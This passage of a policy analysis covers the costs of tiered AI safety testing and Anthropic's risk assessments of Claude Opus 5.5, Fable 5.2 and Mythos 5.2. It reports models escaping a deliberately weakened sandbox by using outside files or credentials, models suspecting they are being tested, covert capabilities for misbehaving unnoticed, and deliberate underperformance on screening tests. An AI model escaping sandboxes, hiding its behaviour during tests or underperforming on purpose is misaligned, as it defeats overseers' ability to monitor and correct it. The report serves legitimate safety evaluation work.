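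Cheaper alignment tests remove much of the conflict. By the earlier estimate, an automated audit with Petri costs about $850 in input tokens, so auditing all 150 exempt models would cost around $130,000. Asking 500 short questions on biology and hacking, at 5 cents each, would add at most $25 per model. If these tests wrongly flagged 5% of the exempt models, seven or eight would go on to tier 2 for about $750,000, which is more than the tests themselves would cost. The total would still be only about $6.9 million. Dividing tests between the tiers by price therefore makes more sense than putting capability tests in one tier and most alignment tests in the other.

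If high scores on a screening test bring stricter duties, companies have a reason to make their models score low. Vanschoren calls for safeguards against deliberate underperformance by developers. Someone other than the developer should therefore run at least some of the tier 1 tests, or check how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5

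Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 combined large automated tests with smaller ones that used experts or outsiders:

| Subject | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Several evaluations, including an exercise with expert teams | Could help with known weapons but not new ones |
| Hacking | Anthropic's own test suite | At or above Claude Mythos 5.1, with no sign of new attack methods |
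| AI research | Internal measures and outside tests by METR | Far from replacing research staff |
| Alignment | Automated audit, plus longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents | Best audit result of any model Anthropic had tested |

The audit is the automated part of the alignment evidence. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it includes roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test, and names METR and the firm Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release.

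METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, without payment, and used five tasks. That is far less than the month and few million dollars in its 2024 protocol. METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to judge the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Its work therefore supports the finding on AI research but gives no independent support for the finding on alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text, although METR approved the final version.

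Anthropic combined the results mostly by comparing Opus 5.5 with earlier models. In biology, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic therefore gave it the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use. On alignment, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm remained "low", as in its August Risk Report.

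The history of that rating shows how capability tests can change a judgement about alignment. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk "very low", considering the model's alignment together with its covert capabilities, the abilities it would need to misbehave without anyone noticing. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating to "low" because incidents during tests of hacking ability had accidentally provided evidence about alignment.

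When Anthropic tested the released model, Opus 5.5, as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so making it refuse more often would have reduced some of that help. A good score on an audit of a model's unprompted behaviour doesn't show that the model will refuse to help a criminal, so the biological and cyber safeguards matter even for a model with a low misalignment risk.

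### The next release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two share one underlying model, with stricter safeguards in Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card, which describes a biology exercise in which expert teams worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

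The alignment argument again describes how the model differs from previous ones. Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities, which weakened some of its claims, but judged the remaining evidence sufficient and left the risk at "low". Mowshowitz likes this format but worries that a company can dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. If five successive models were each 20% better at avoiding detection, the last would be about 2.5 times as good as the one the argument first described. A full reassessment at fixed intervals would reveal the cumulative change.

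Mowshowitz also asks what biology or hacking result would have changed Anthropic's mind. This is a fair objection, and an indicative threshold would answer it. He disputes the finding on AI research too. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28, which includes the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as a threshold. That estimate was for a stronger internal model, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 had reached that threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said a day after the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

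The new model's sandbox results can be compared directly with those of earlier ones. Anthropic put each model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

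| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Weakening the sandbox makes escape easier, so a low score is less likely to reflect inability and more likely to reflect inclination. The fall from 39% to about 3% is far too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain the difference between the last two models. Between those two models, the share of known software vulnerabilities that the model could rediscover rose from 81.3% to 89.6%. Ability therefore grew while the escape rate stayed about the same, much as in the invented example. Multiplying the two figures would be a mistake because finding a known bug and leaving a sandbox are different acts.

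The escape rates may also be low because the models recognised that they were being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also relies on outside tests, monitoring during training, studies of the model's internals and reviews of transcripts of its own staff using the model.
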